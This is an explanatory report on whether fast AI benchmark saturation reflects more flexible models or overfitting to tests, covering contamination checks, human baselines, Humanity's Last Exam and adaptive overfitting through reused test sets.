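# Does rapid benchmark saturation show flexible AI ability or overfitting to tests?

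## Benchmarks, saturation and the two explanations of a high score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. One of the best known, MMLU, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Moritz Hardt remarks in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that technology executives recite their company's MMLU score to shareholders. In other benchmarks, a system writes a program and software checks whether it works. The scoring leaves little to opinion, and *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts this with the Turing test, in which a human judge decides whether the other party in a conversation is a machine.

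People use benchmarks mainly to estimate how well a method will do elsewhere, and few care about the questions themselves. For example, 118 of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark behind much of the progress of the 2010s, are dog breeds, though most of its users had no particular interest in dogs.

Older AI benchmarks stayed useful for longer than newer ones do. Researchers were still using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998, two decades after its release, and ImageNet supported steady improvements for nearly ten years. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks now often reach saturation, roughly the point where the best systems all score near the top, within two years of release and sometimes within months. (Language models wrote the first draft of that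 report, published by the research organisation RAND, and human researchers checked and revised it.) People who follow AI disagree about whether benchmarks saturate faster because systems have become more flexible or because developers have become better at producing high scores.

### Why test questions stay out of the training data

A machine-learning system gets its abilities from training, in which a program adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large collection of examples. Modern systems have so many of these numbers that they could fit almost any collection, even one with randomly assigned answers, so good results on the training examples prove very little. Researchers therefore train the system on some of the examples (the training set) and score it on the rest (the test set). According to *Datasets*, a textbook chapter on the history of such collections, the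 TIMIT speech recordings of 1988 were already split this way, and MNIST has 60,000 digits for training and 10,000 for testing.

*Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains the reason with an example of two students. One memorises the answers to every past exam. The other has a poor memory but picks up patterns, and gets about 90% right. The memoriser scores 100% if the teacher reuses old questions but cannot answer new ones, on which the second student may still get 90%. The second student's skill generalizes, meaning that it carries over to new cases. The memoriser shows overfitting, in which gains on a particular test do not carry over to new cases of the same ability.

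Suppose a test has M questions and a system gets a penalty L of 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one. The test error is the average penalty, (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_M) / M. Researchers want to know the generalization error, which is the average penalty over an endless supply of questions from the same source, but nobody can compute it. The test error is an unbiased estimate of the generalization error, meaning that it is right on average, if the builders did not use the test questions in making the system and the questions are a random draw from the source the researcher cares about, as the University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* explain.

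Both conditions are hard to meet for language models. Developers train them on huge amounts of text scraped from the web, so an outsider who tests a model usually does not know, as Hardt says, whether its training data included something close to the test. Few jobs consist of answering multiple-choice questions, so the test data rarely come from the same source as the tasks that matter. A test set can reveal that a model has overfit its training data, but it is unclear, according to the textbook, how we would know if the model had also overfit the test set.

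### Two meanings of saturation

"Saturation" can mean either that AI systems have reached the human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same test, or that the test no longer separates the best systems from one another. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses the second meaning, without reference to human scores. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are near the test's practical ceiling and so close together that chance could explain the gaps. A statistical index based on this definition showed high saturation in 29 of the 60 language benchmarks examined.

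A benchmark can still distinguish between models that have all passed the human baseline. If people average 60% on a test and three models score 65%, 78% and 92%, all three beat the human average, but their scores are far enough apart to rank them.

A benchmark can also largely stop separating leading models before they match human experts, as MMLU did. Human experts score about 90% on it. GPT-3 scored about 43% when the test came out in 2020, and GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that many leading models then clustered in the high 80s, a few points apart. Several models have since passed 90%, and some developers have dropped the test. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported MMLU score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, though it cautions that developers may also leave out a test because of cost or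 positioning.

Models' scores can also cluster far below any ceiling, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. A stagnant test may start to separate models again when a new kind of system appears, such as one that reasons at length or uses tools. The human baseline depends on who took the test and under what conditions, which evaluators often document poorly.

Neither event shows whether the systems have mastered the subject. Akhtar and colleagues treat saturation as neutral. It can mean that models can do the task if the test is valid, but it may mean only that a poor test can no longer distinguish between them.

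### The two explanations

One explanation for fast saturation is that AI methods have become more flexible. A general-purpose model now starts with so much knowledge and skill that a new test poses few new problems, and developers can solve those quickly with existing methods.

The breadth of recent gains supports this. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) criticises how people read coding benchmarks, but accepts that developers of large general-purpose models typically report gains on many tests at once, including tests unrelated to code. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, looked for tuning directly. It sorted benchmarks by whether a leading laboratory had ever publicly reported a score on them, then estimated each model's ability separately from the two groups.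 Tuning should make models look stronger on the reported tests, but the difference was not much larger than random sorting would produce. This is decent evidence against crude tuning to a few showcase tests, but weaker evidence against subtler tuning, since a laboratory can train towards a test whose score it never publishes.

The rival explanation is overfitting. Developers have become better at getting high scores, and part of the gain does not carry over to other tasks. This can happen without cheating. Test questions are posted online and end up in training data, and developers train on practice tasks that resemble the test. Some questions contain clues that lead to the right answer without the skill being tested, and test designers favour narrow tasks because software can score them. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) attributes much of the problem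 to benchmarks in general, because defining a task precisely enough to score it also makes it possible for developers to train on it.

In *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, Yarin Gal uses car emissions tests to show how an evaluation can fail. Regulators capped the pollution measured in a test but did not forbid manufacturers from lowering a car's emissions only during the test. Manufacturers did this to sell cars, which led to a recall of 8.5 million cars in Europe.

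Some recent evidence for overfitting comes from programming. Lo and Lo built a test called MaxxBench by slightly changing the requirements or starting code of tasks in an existing benchmark. Models that did well on the original tasks did much worse on the changed ones. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reproduced the study with 89 pairs of tasks and concluded that leading models may be overfitting to specific benchmarks. A changed task can also be harder, so the size of the drop depends partly on how closely the two versions match in difficulty.

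Both explanations can be partly true of the same score. Shibaev and colleagues use the example of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues from 12 projects written in Python. A high score there could reflect skill that carries over to other coding, skill limited to this family of tasks, tuning to the test's format and tools, accidental leakage of the questions, or some mixture, and researchers have no standard way of telling which. The same training can also produce both test-specific gains and broader skill, just as rehearsing the route of a driving test makes someone better at that route and also, a bit, at driving. For any given gain, researchers still have to find out how much of it carries over, and how far.

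### Four checks on a score

Four checks help distinguish the two explanations, each further from the original test than the one before. In the first, someone other than the developer reruns the same questions. According to Sarma and colleagues, developers often report scores from unusual prompts, and outside evaluators often get substantially lower scores. A rerun reveals this discrepancy but does not detect memorised answers, because the model gets those right every time.

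A fresh test uses new questions written to the same design, so having seen the old questions in training helps a model much less. But no two sets of questions are equally hard, so a drop in one model's score on the fresh test is hard to interpret alone. Hardt summarises research on image recognition as showing that accuracy changes from one dataset to the next, even between similar ones, while the ranking of models mostly stays the same. A drop that other models do not share is therefore informative.

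A related test is a different benchmark meant to measure the same ability. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) shows why researchers need one by distinguishing two kinds of overfitting. In sample overfitting, a robot's control system fits the particular cases in a test, and new cases of the same sort will expose the problem. In distribution overfitting, the system fits the narrow range of situations from which the cases come. It then does well on new cases from that range, and the weakness appears only in a test drawn from a different range of situations.

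Shibaev and colleagues ran this kind of check on coding models. About 46% of SWE-bench Verified comes from one project, the web framework Django. The researchers created three other kinds of task from Django's code: writing a missing function, finishing a half-written one and repairing a broken one. They gave these to models that other groups had trained on worked solutions to SWE-bench-style problems. If the training had taught general coding skill, it should have helped with different tasks in the same code. It gave little or no gain on those tasks or on a separate set of self-contained programming puzzles. The models were small by current standards, so the result is better evidence about inexpensive add-on training than about the largest commercial systems.

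The last check is to try the model on real work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which an AI agent, a model that uses software tools over many steps, wrote code that functioned but still needed significant human work on documentation, formatting and quality before a project could use it. An automatic test would have passed that code. Real tasks also have vague instructions and settings that a test cannot fully reproduce. Trials on real work are the most relevant and the hardest to run, because researchers cannot feasibly repeat them hundreds of times, as *Open-World Evaluations* notes.

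### An invented example

Suppose, as an invented example, that a benchmark has 1,000 arithmetic word problems. Models A and B both score 90%, and an older model scores 60%. An outside group reruns the test on A and B and gets the same scores. The group then writes 1,000 new problems of the same kind, and a related test in which a model has to find the mistake in a pupil's worked solution.

| | Benchmark | Fresh test | Related test |
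|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Model A | 90% | 89% | 78% |
| Model B | 90% | 71% | 59% |

Model A's one-point drop on the fresh test could easily be chance. With 1,000 questions in each test, the typical chance difference between two such scores is √((0.90 × 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.11) / 1,000), or about 1.4 points. Model B drops 19 points, about eleven times what chance would typically produce. Harder questions are unlikely to explain the drop, because the other two models' scores hold steady, so some of B's 90% must have depended on the particular questions in the old test. Compared with the older model, B gained 30 points on the benchmark and 11 on the fresh test. A little over a third of its gain carried over to new questions, so both explanations are true of B.

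The related test matters most for A. A scored 78% on it, against 50% for the older model, so its improvement extends to a task that looks quite different, and flexible ability is the natural explanation. If A had scored 52%, its 89% on fresh problems would still show a gain, but one limited to the benchmark's style of question. This pattern is known as shallow generalization, and training on thousands of practice problems in that style could produce it without any leaked questions. B's 59% on the related test fits its score on fresh problems and suggests that B made a modest real gain but that its benchmark score is inflated. If B had matched A's 78%, the first thing to question would be the related test, which might also have leaked or might measure something else.

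A school that wanted to use model A to mark homework would still have to try it on homework, because none of the three tests includes bad handwriting, missing pages or half-right answers.

### Why forecasters care

Forecasters may estimate when AI systems will be able to do most office work by plotting benchmark scores by year and extending the line. This is useful only if the scores track ability outside the test. If familiarity with the test added ten points to every model's score, the scores would be too high but the slope would still be right. An error that grows over time is worse because it looks the same as progress on a chart. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes something like this, with test sets now appearing in the data for the first stage of training and traces of them in later stages. Scores on MMLU bunched together, and Sarma and colleagues consider it unclear whether the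 models had converged in ability or their developers had all optimized for the same target.

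## The argument from faster saturation to more flexible methods

### The Dynabench chart

The best-known evidence that benchmarks saturate faster than they used to is a chart in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021). The paper presents a website where people write test questions meant to fool current models, and uses the chart to explain why the field needed such a site. Each line on the chart tracks a popular benchmark, starting at the first published result and climbing towards the human score.

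The benchmarks use different units, so the lines need a common scale. Contextual AI, a company that published an updated version of the chart in 2023, explained the calculation. Each score becomes

(score − human score) / |starting score − human score|

where the starting score is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The starting score always lands on −1 and the human score on 0. If the first models scored 70% and people score 90%, a later model with 85% gets (85 − 90) / 20 = −0.25, and one with 95% gets +0.25.

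On this scale the newer lines are far steeper. According to *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*, a review of language tests that reproduces the chart, models took more than 15 years to beat people on MNIST and on Switchboard, a set of telephone conversations to transcribe. They took about one year on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. GLUE's designers did not expect such fast progress. They wrote in 2018 that solving GLUE was "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods", which reuse on one task what a model learned on another.

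The chart then spread well beyond its original purpose. Contextual AI notes that scientists and publications, including the journal *Science*, used it as a quick way to show that AI progress is accelerating. Our World in Data republishes the numbers up to 2023 in *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*, but labels the benchmarks as abilities. GLUE becomes "Language understanding", and HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the likeliest continuation of a short scene, becomes "Predictive reasoning". Someone who sees the "Language understanding" line cross the human level could easily take it as a fact about language understanding in general, though the data cover only GLUE.

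Kiela and colleagues themselves warned against that reading. They reported that models with over 90% on two standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another scored no higher than 50% on later rounds of a harder version. Guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%. People wrote the harder questions specifically to fool models of this kind, so the drop partly reflects how the writers chose the questions.

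### How long benchmarks have lasted

The table below extends the comparison to the end of 2026. The figures for the older language and speech tests come from the review and from *Dynatask* (2022), a later paper about the same website. The ImageNet dates come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). The launch months of MMLU, GPQA and MMLU-Pro come from Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page on a score-tracking site and a weaker source than the benchmarks' own papers. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) reports that leading models had matched or passed human level on GPQA. The scores for Humanity's Last Exam come from Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026).

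The results on the newest tests come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which published those for ARC-AGI-3 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and QbitAI, which reported the FrontierMath result in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The Decoder covered OpenAI's decision on SWE-bench Verified in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The most recent source is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which presents a Google DeepMind test of questions that people find easy.

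| Benchmark | Launch | Milestone | Time from launch | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard (telephone speech) | 1992 | Human baseline | Over 15 years | |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1998 | Human baseline | Over 15 years | |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 2009 | Human baseline, 2015 | About 6 years | Baseline is one person's score |
| GLUE (language) | 2018 | Human baseline | About 1 year | |
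| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 2018 | Human baseline | About 1 year | Changed questions: successor to SQuAD 1.1 |
| SuperGLUE (language) | 2019 | Human baseline | 1 year or less | Changed questions: successor to GLUE |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | September 2020 | 90%, 2024 | About 4 years | |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | November 2023 | Human level by April 2025 | Under 18 months | |
| MMLU-Pro (harder MMLU) | June 2024 | About 91% | Under 2½ years | Changed questions |
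| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | August 2024 | OpenAI stopped recommending it, February 2026 | 18 months | Developer's own audit found faulty tests |
| Humanity's Last Exam (over 100 subjects) | January 2025 | 48.4%, February 2026 | Not near the ceiling after 13 months | Questions changed in April 2025 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research mathematics) | July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months | Changed questions: 50 at launch, 43 after corrections |
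| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar puzzle games) | March 2026 | 62.7%, or 99.9% with software features designed by OpenAI, September 2026 | 6 months | Depends on the harness, the software around the model |
| Humanity's First Exam (easy questions) | November 2026 | 96–98% for the top five models | At launch | Developer's own figures |

Gaps of a few months between rows mean little because the milestones differ. But most of the fall in lifetimes happened before 2020. GLUE, released in 2018, lasted about a year, MMLU lasted about four, and FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted 14 months. Since GLUE, lifetimes have varied without a clear downward trend, while the questions have become much harder. Contextual AI noticed the start of this in 2023. The curves became slightly less steep after models saturated GLUE and SuperGLUE, when researchers built harder benchmarks and began testing models with few or no worked examples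 of the task.

A chart of famous benchmarks may also be unrepresentative. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in language and vision. For about half of them, researchers had reported results at fewer than three points in time, too few to show a trend. The paper also sorted 1,079 longer record histories by shape. In 460, scores grew steadily. In 378, they came close to the highest result early and then barely moved, and in 241 they stayed flat for a long time before a sudden jump.

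Early flattening was therefore common but not the usual pattern. The sorting included only histories with at least five records over at least a year, so it left out any benchmark that models solved within months. It also does not separate solved tests from abandoned ones, since both produce a flat line. The data end in mid-2022, before most of the recent benchmarks in the table existed.

Newer data from Akhtar and colleagues better fit the idea that benchmarks have short lifetimes. In their sample of 60 language benchmarks, 42.9% of those less than two years old counted as saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. If a typical benchmark still took a decade to saturate, almost none of the young ones should have been saturated.

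### From speed to flexibility

The argument that people draw from these lifetimes has four premises and a conclusion:

1. New benchmarks go from their first results to near the top in a year or two, where some older ones took more than a decade.
2. The new tests are at least as hard as the old ones.
3. Developers have not increased the effort they put into each test by enough to explain the difference.
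4. Models get their high scores mainly through the ability that the test is supposed to measure.
5. So current methods can take on a new kind of task with less adaptation than older methods needed, which is what "more flexible" means here.

*Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* comes closest to making this argument. It says that transfer learning made language models so much more powerful that they outgrew the existing benchmarks. Kiela and colleagues also credit real advances, including more computing power and models that learn from large amounts of text before they are given any particular task.

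However, the two sources that supplied the best-known evidence of faster saturation both reject the claim that high scores reflect the intended ability. Kiela and colleagues say that unwanted patterns in the test data make many benchmarks artificially easy. The review asks whether the new scores mean that language processing is solved and answers, "Far from it."

The argument is much stronger if it starts from the range of tasks one system can do. A system built for MNIST could only read digits, and a different team built another system to transcribe Switchboard. Even the models that beat people on GLUE usually had extra training on examples of each task. Today a single general-purpose model writes software, answers questions about law and solves mathematics problems. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, produced both the FrontierMath and the ARC-AGI-3 scores in the table.

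Tricks that raise a score on one test usually don't help on an unrelated one. Memorised answers to chemistry questions, for example, don't help a model in a puzzle game. So if models succeed on many unrelated tests without being flexible, either developers prepared for each test separately or the tests share a weakness.

### How much speed and breadth count for

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the other is true. The odds after seeing the evidence are the odds before, multiplied by this ratio.

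Let F be the claim that most of the recent gain in scores carries over to tasks developers did not prepare for, and let T be the claim that most of it does not. Suppose someone starts by thinking F and T are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. All the numbers that follow are invented.

Speed alone is weak evidence for F. If F is true, new benchmarks will saturate fast with a probability of perhaps 0.9. But under T the probability is perhaps 0.6, because developers who train towards a test also reach top scores quickly. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which raises belief in F from 50% to 60%.

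Now suppose that one model does well on ten unrelated tests that its developer did not train it for. This might have a probability of 0.6 under F, since even a flexible model could fail some of the tests, and perhaps 0.05 under T. The ratio is 0.6 / 0.05 = 12, which raises belief in F from 50% to about 92%. It would be wrong to multiply this ratio by the earlier one to get 18. A model that passes new tests without preparation will also saturate them quickly, so speed adds little evidence once the breadth is known.

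The breadth evidence loses almost all its force if the developer trained for the tests, and outsiders can rarely check whether it did. Suppose there is a 30% chance under T that the developer prepared for all ten tests, on purpose or by accident, and that a model prepared this way would do well with probability 0.6. The probability of the scores under T is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.215. The likelihood ratio drops from 12 to about 2.8, and the probability of F is 74% instead of 92%.

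The ten tests also have to differ in more than subject. Ten multiple-choice exams in ten subjects share a format, and a developer who trains a model to handle that format improves its score on all of them. Together they might provide only as much evidence as two or three independent tests.

### Money, late launches and easy grading

Speed is weaker evidence of flexibility because several other things can also produce it. One is that far more people and computers now work on AI. If a benchmark takes 300 serious attempts to solve, it lasts 15 years at 20 attempts a year and one year at 300, even if the attempts are no better. Ott and colleagues cite an analysis of 25 popular benchmarks in which long-running partnerships between universities and large technology companies dominated the record-setting.

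Some evidence suggests that attention to a particular test is not the main cause of its saturation. Akhtar and colleagues measured how often researchers cite each benchmark and how often developers include it in their reports. Once they accounted for the benchmark's age, neither had a statistically significant relationship with saturation. This is only a rough check, since citations are a poor measure of how much a company trains its models for a test.

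More computing power is also only sometimes a rival explanation for faster saturation. If a developer uses it to train a model for one benchmark, that benchmark saturates faster for reasons unrelated to flexibility. But when the developer uses it to build one large model that improves at everything, the computing power speeds up saturation by making the model more flexible.

Some benchmarks may also saturate faster because they were launched when systems were already closer to human performance. ImageNet lasted about six years, but people had worked on image recognition long before its launch in 2009. AI Impacts could not establish when the first successful image classifiers appeared, but it points to LeNet, a pioneering system from 1998, and counts more than 14 years from the earliest attempts to the level of an untrained person in 2012. Reaching the level of a trained person took three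 more years. A benchmark with the same pictures would have lasted about 17 years if launched in 1998, but only three if launched in 2012.

Launching tests late can make steady progress look like acceleration. If models gain 5 points a year on some ability, a test takes 20 years to saturate when the best score at launch is 0% and 4 years when it is 80%. Designers have a reason to wait, because a test on which every model scores zero cannot rank the models. But late launches explain only part of the table, since the best score at launch was about 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and about 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3.

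The preference for tasks that software can grade may also speed up saturation, if models improve faster on those tasks than on work without an answer key. Scale AI, which helped make Humanity's Last Exam, says the exam's questions have precise, closed-ended answers so that evaluation is automatic and cheap. If this format alone caused fast saturation, benchmarks with multiple-choice or similar answers should saturate more than those where a model writes freely. Akhtar and colleagues compared 28 benchmarks of the first kind with 31 of the second and found no meaningful difference. But every benchmark in both groups has an agreed scoring rule, so the comparison doesn't cover work that nobody has managed to score.

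### Scores have no natural scale

The steepness of a line also depends on how the chart is scaled. The Dynabench chart puts the first models' score at −1 and human performance at 0, so the same distance can represent very different amounts of progress. If people score 90%, a two-point gain covers a tenth of the distance when the first models score 70%, but all of it when they score 88%. When a benchmark paper reports only weak first models, later models can easily make large early gains on the chart.

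Ott and colleagues describe why better scales are hard to build. The worst sensible score is often not zero. A yes-or-no test with equal numbers of each answer has a floor of 50%, because random guessing gets half right. The best possible score may be below 100%, because some official answers are wrong. Finding the true floor and ceiling requires studying each benchmark by hand, which was not feasible for thousands of them. The researchers instead measured each gain as a share of the distance between the first and the best reported result, so every benchmark ends at 100% of its own range, whether or not anybody solved it.

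Even the count of saturated benchmarks depends on a choice of this sort. Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the gap that chance could produce to get a ratio R. Their index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the top models are nearly tied. To stop huge test sets from dominating the results, they treat a test with n questions as if it had only √n.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and its top five models score between 86% and 90%. If we treat it as a test of about 32 questions, the typical chance gap is 8.2 points, R is 0.49 and the index is 0.79, which counts as high saturation. With all 1,000 questions, the chance gap is 1.5 points, R is about 2.8 and the index is below 0.001, which counts as very low. The researchers tested this choice and found that the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% of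 benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. Their ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more secure than their finding that almost half are saturated.

Kelly and colleagues show how much a scoring rule can matter, using 544 easy prompts arranged in families of four related ones. Across 12 representative models, nearly all scored close to perfect when one success in several attempts was enough. When a model had to succeed consistently across repeats and variants, scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, and the top five of the 18 models tested averaged 85.8%. Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent questions in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Whether the test is saturated or separates the same models well therefore depends on the scoring rule. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is meant to reduce dependence on the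 scale of any single test by estimating one ability score from many benchmarks together.

### Weak human baselines

Most of the older lifetimes in the table end when a model passes the human baseline, so a low baseline shortens them. The standard ImageNet baseline comes from only two annotators, who practised on a few hundred images to learn the categories. The better one had an error rate of 5.1% on 1,500 test images. A model reached 4.5% in 2015, and researchers took this as the moment machines passed people. With 1,500 images, the annotator's error rate has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, as large as the gap between the person and the model.

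Choosing a different person would have moved the date by years. AI Impacts had five people try the task without such training. They got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%, which a model had already beaten in 2012. Nobody knows how well a really talented and practised person could do, because people do not compete at sorting photographs into 1,000 categories.

GLUE's human scores came from crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online and have little reason to think hard about an unclear question. In some tasks, even careful people disagree about the right answer. *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* cites work by Bowman and Dahl on how a model can score above people by exploiting clues about such disagreements.

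Suppose that 60% of people would answer yes to a question and 40% would answer no, and that the benchmark's makers use one randomly chosen person's answer as the correct one. Another randomly chosen person will match it 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a model that always gives the more popular answer will match it 60% of the time. The model beats the human baseline by eight percentage points on such questions without understanding them any better. The review also reports that models had passed human performance on most GLUE tasks but on some, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, still fell short of a stricter standard based on agreement among five people.

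This weakens the claim that models with human-level language ability saturated GLUE within a year. It affects the newest entries in the table less. FrontierMath Tier 4 counts as saturated because a model solved almost all the problems, regardless of how well any group of people did.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025, after models had passed 90% on MMLU, and intended it to remain useful for longer. It has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, and about 41% of them are mathematics. One question requires translating part of a Roman tombstone inscription, and another is about the bones of hummingbirds. The best model at launch, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.3%. Live Science reports that human experts score about 90% in their own fields, but this figure combines many people, and no single expert would get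 close to 90% on the whole exam.

The low starting score was partly a result of how the makers chose the questions. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), they tested each proposed question on leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. More than 70,000 submission attempts produced about 13,000 questions that stumped the models. Experts reviewed those, and the makers narrowed them down to 2,500. Any model used in the filtering was therefore bound to do badly on the questions that remained.

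This selection effect can make an unchanged model look worse and a new model look better. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of correctly answering each of 5,000 draft questions and a 20% chance on each of another 5,000, for an average of 55%. The makers keep only the questions it misses, which will be about 500 of the easier ones and 4,000 of the harder ones. If the same model takes this exam, it will get about 450 + 800 = 1,250 of the 4,500 questions right, or 28%.

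Now suppose another company releases a model that also averages 55% but whose strengths and weaknesses are unrelated to those of the first. It will score about 55% on the exam. The best score would appear to double in a month on a chart, although the new model is no better than the old one.

Real language models tend to find the same questions hard, so the effect is probably much smaller than in this example. DeepSeek R1 came out in the same month as the exam, too late to have had much of a role in the filtering, yet o1 still had the top score at launch. If a model could avoid the filter's effect just by differing from the models used for filtering, R1 should have done far better.

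The makers also changed the exam after its release. In April 2025, Scale AI announced that they had removed questions that outsiders had correctly reported as faulty, along with questions that a model could easily answer by searching the web, and had replaced some of them with reserve questions. Scale AI says that models scored about the same on both versions, so the launch score is a reasonable though inexact starting point. The makers also keep a private set of questions to check periodically whether models have overfit the public ones.

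Scores rose quickly from there. The peer-reviewed version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), appeared in *Nature* in January. A South Korean newspaper article, *AI도 쩔쩔맨 '인류 마지막 시험' 공개… 한국인도 출제* (전, 2026), reported the Center for AI Safety's own results at that time as 38.3% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 29.9% for GPT-5.2, 25.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 21.8% for DeepSeek 3.2. These scores were still far enough apart to rank the models. By 12 February, Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Google's model that reasons for longer, held the record at 48.4%. The exam's makers had written at launch that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, so progress was slightly slower than they thought possible.

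The Dynabench scale runs from −1 at the starting score to 0 at the human level. With o1's 8.3% as the start and 90% as the human level, a score of 48.4% corresponds to (48.4 − 90) / (90 − 8.3), or −0.51, so models covered about half the distance in 13 months. The filter helps to explain why the early scores were so low, but it cannot easily explain the rise, because later models had to answer expert-approved questions that earlier models had got wrong. Some of the rise could still come from training on similar questions or on the public questions themselves.

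The February record is a lower bound on today's best score, because developers have since released several stronger models. By October 2026, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methods page of the model-ranking company Artificial Analysis, listed the exam as a legacy evaluation and included a version named HLE-Diamond in the company's main index. Scale AI says that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on closed-ended scientific questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own.

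## Repeated use of the same test set

Private questions, like those held back from the public version of Humanity's Last Exam, help to reveal whether a developer has trained on the public ones. But a test can become misleading even when nobody trains on it, because developers use the scores to decide which models to keep. Each new model then depends partly on how earlier models did on the same questions, which is called adaptive overfitting. If this is common, some of the rise in benchmark scores doesn't reflect greater ability.

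### How picking winners inflates a score

Suppose a laboratory builds 1,000 versions of a model that differ only in trivial settings, and each version would answer 80% of questions correctly in the long run. On a test with 10,000 questions, luck typically moves a score by √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000), or 0.4 points, so most versions will score between 79.2% and 80.8%. If each version's luck is independent of the others', the highest of the 1,000 scores will be about 81.3%. A laboratory that publishes the top version will then report 81.3% for a model that would score about 80% on a new test.

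The laboratory can then make 1,000 small variations on the winner and choose again. The variations keep most of the winner's lucky answers, so the luck can build up from round to round. A developer benefits from the same effect when it submits many versions to a public leaderboard and reveals only the best one.

Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains why the usual statistical guarantee can fail when a team reuses a test set, or "holdout". The guarantee assumes that the model does not depend on the test data. When a team changes its model because of a test score, the new model does depend on that data, and the score may then keep rising while the model's true performance stays the same.

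### The bound for models chosen in advance

If developers choose all their models before seeing any scores, reuse does surprisingly little damage. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard result called Hoeffding's bound. For one model and n randomly drawn questions, the chance that the test score is more than ε away from the true accuracy is at most 2 exp(−2ε²n). With k models, the chance that at least one score is that far off is at most k times as large, or 2k exp(−2ε²n). Setting this equal to d, the chance of failure we are willing to accept, and solving for ε gives

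ε = √(ln(2k/d) / (2n))

With n = 10,000, k = 1,000 and d = 0.05, the bound is √(ln(40,000) / 20,000), or about 2.3 percentage points. There is at least a 95% chance that all 1,000 scores are within 2.3 points of their true values. The number of models appears inside a logarithm, so going from a thousand models to a million raises the bound only to 3.0 points.

The number of questions matters much more. The table applies the formula to tests of several sizes, again with d = 0.05.

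| Questions | Benchmark of this size | 1 model | 1,000 models | 1,000,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected | 20.7 points | 35.1 points | 45.1 points |
| 500 | SWE-bench Verified | 6.1 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| 2,500 | Humanity's Last Exam | 2.7 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 14,042 | MMLU | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

A model is more likely to get the top score by luck on a small test, but a 35-point error could not account for the rise from about 5% to 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4. Reusing the test set could explain gains of that size only if developers designed models in response to earlier scores.

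### When each model depends on earlier scores

A competitor who knows nothing about a subject can work out a test's answers from the scores alone. Suppose a website scores answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions. The competitor answers "yes" to everything, then changes the first answer to "no" and submits again. If the score goes up, the correct answer is "no". Repeating this for each question reveals every answer after 10,001 submissions.

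Blum and Hardt describe an attack that needs fewer submissions and works even if the website rounds its scores:

1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, choose the answer that most of the remaining lists give.

Each remaining list does slightly better than chance on the test questions, and the majority vote combines these advantages. With 1,000 submissions on 10,000 questions, about 500 lists remain. They get about 50.4% right on average, while their majority vote gets about 57%. The vote would still get 50% on new questions, so its score is inflated by 7 points, about three times the bound for 1,000 models chosen in advance.

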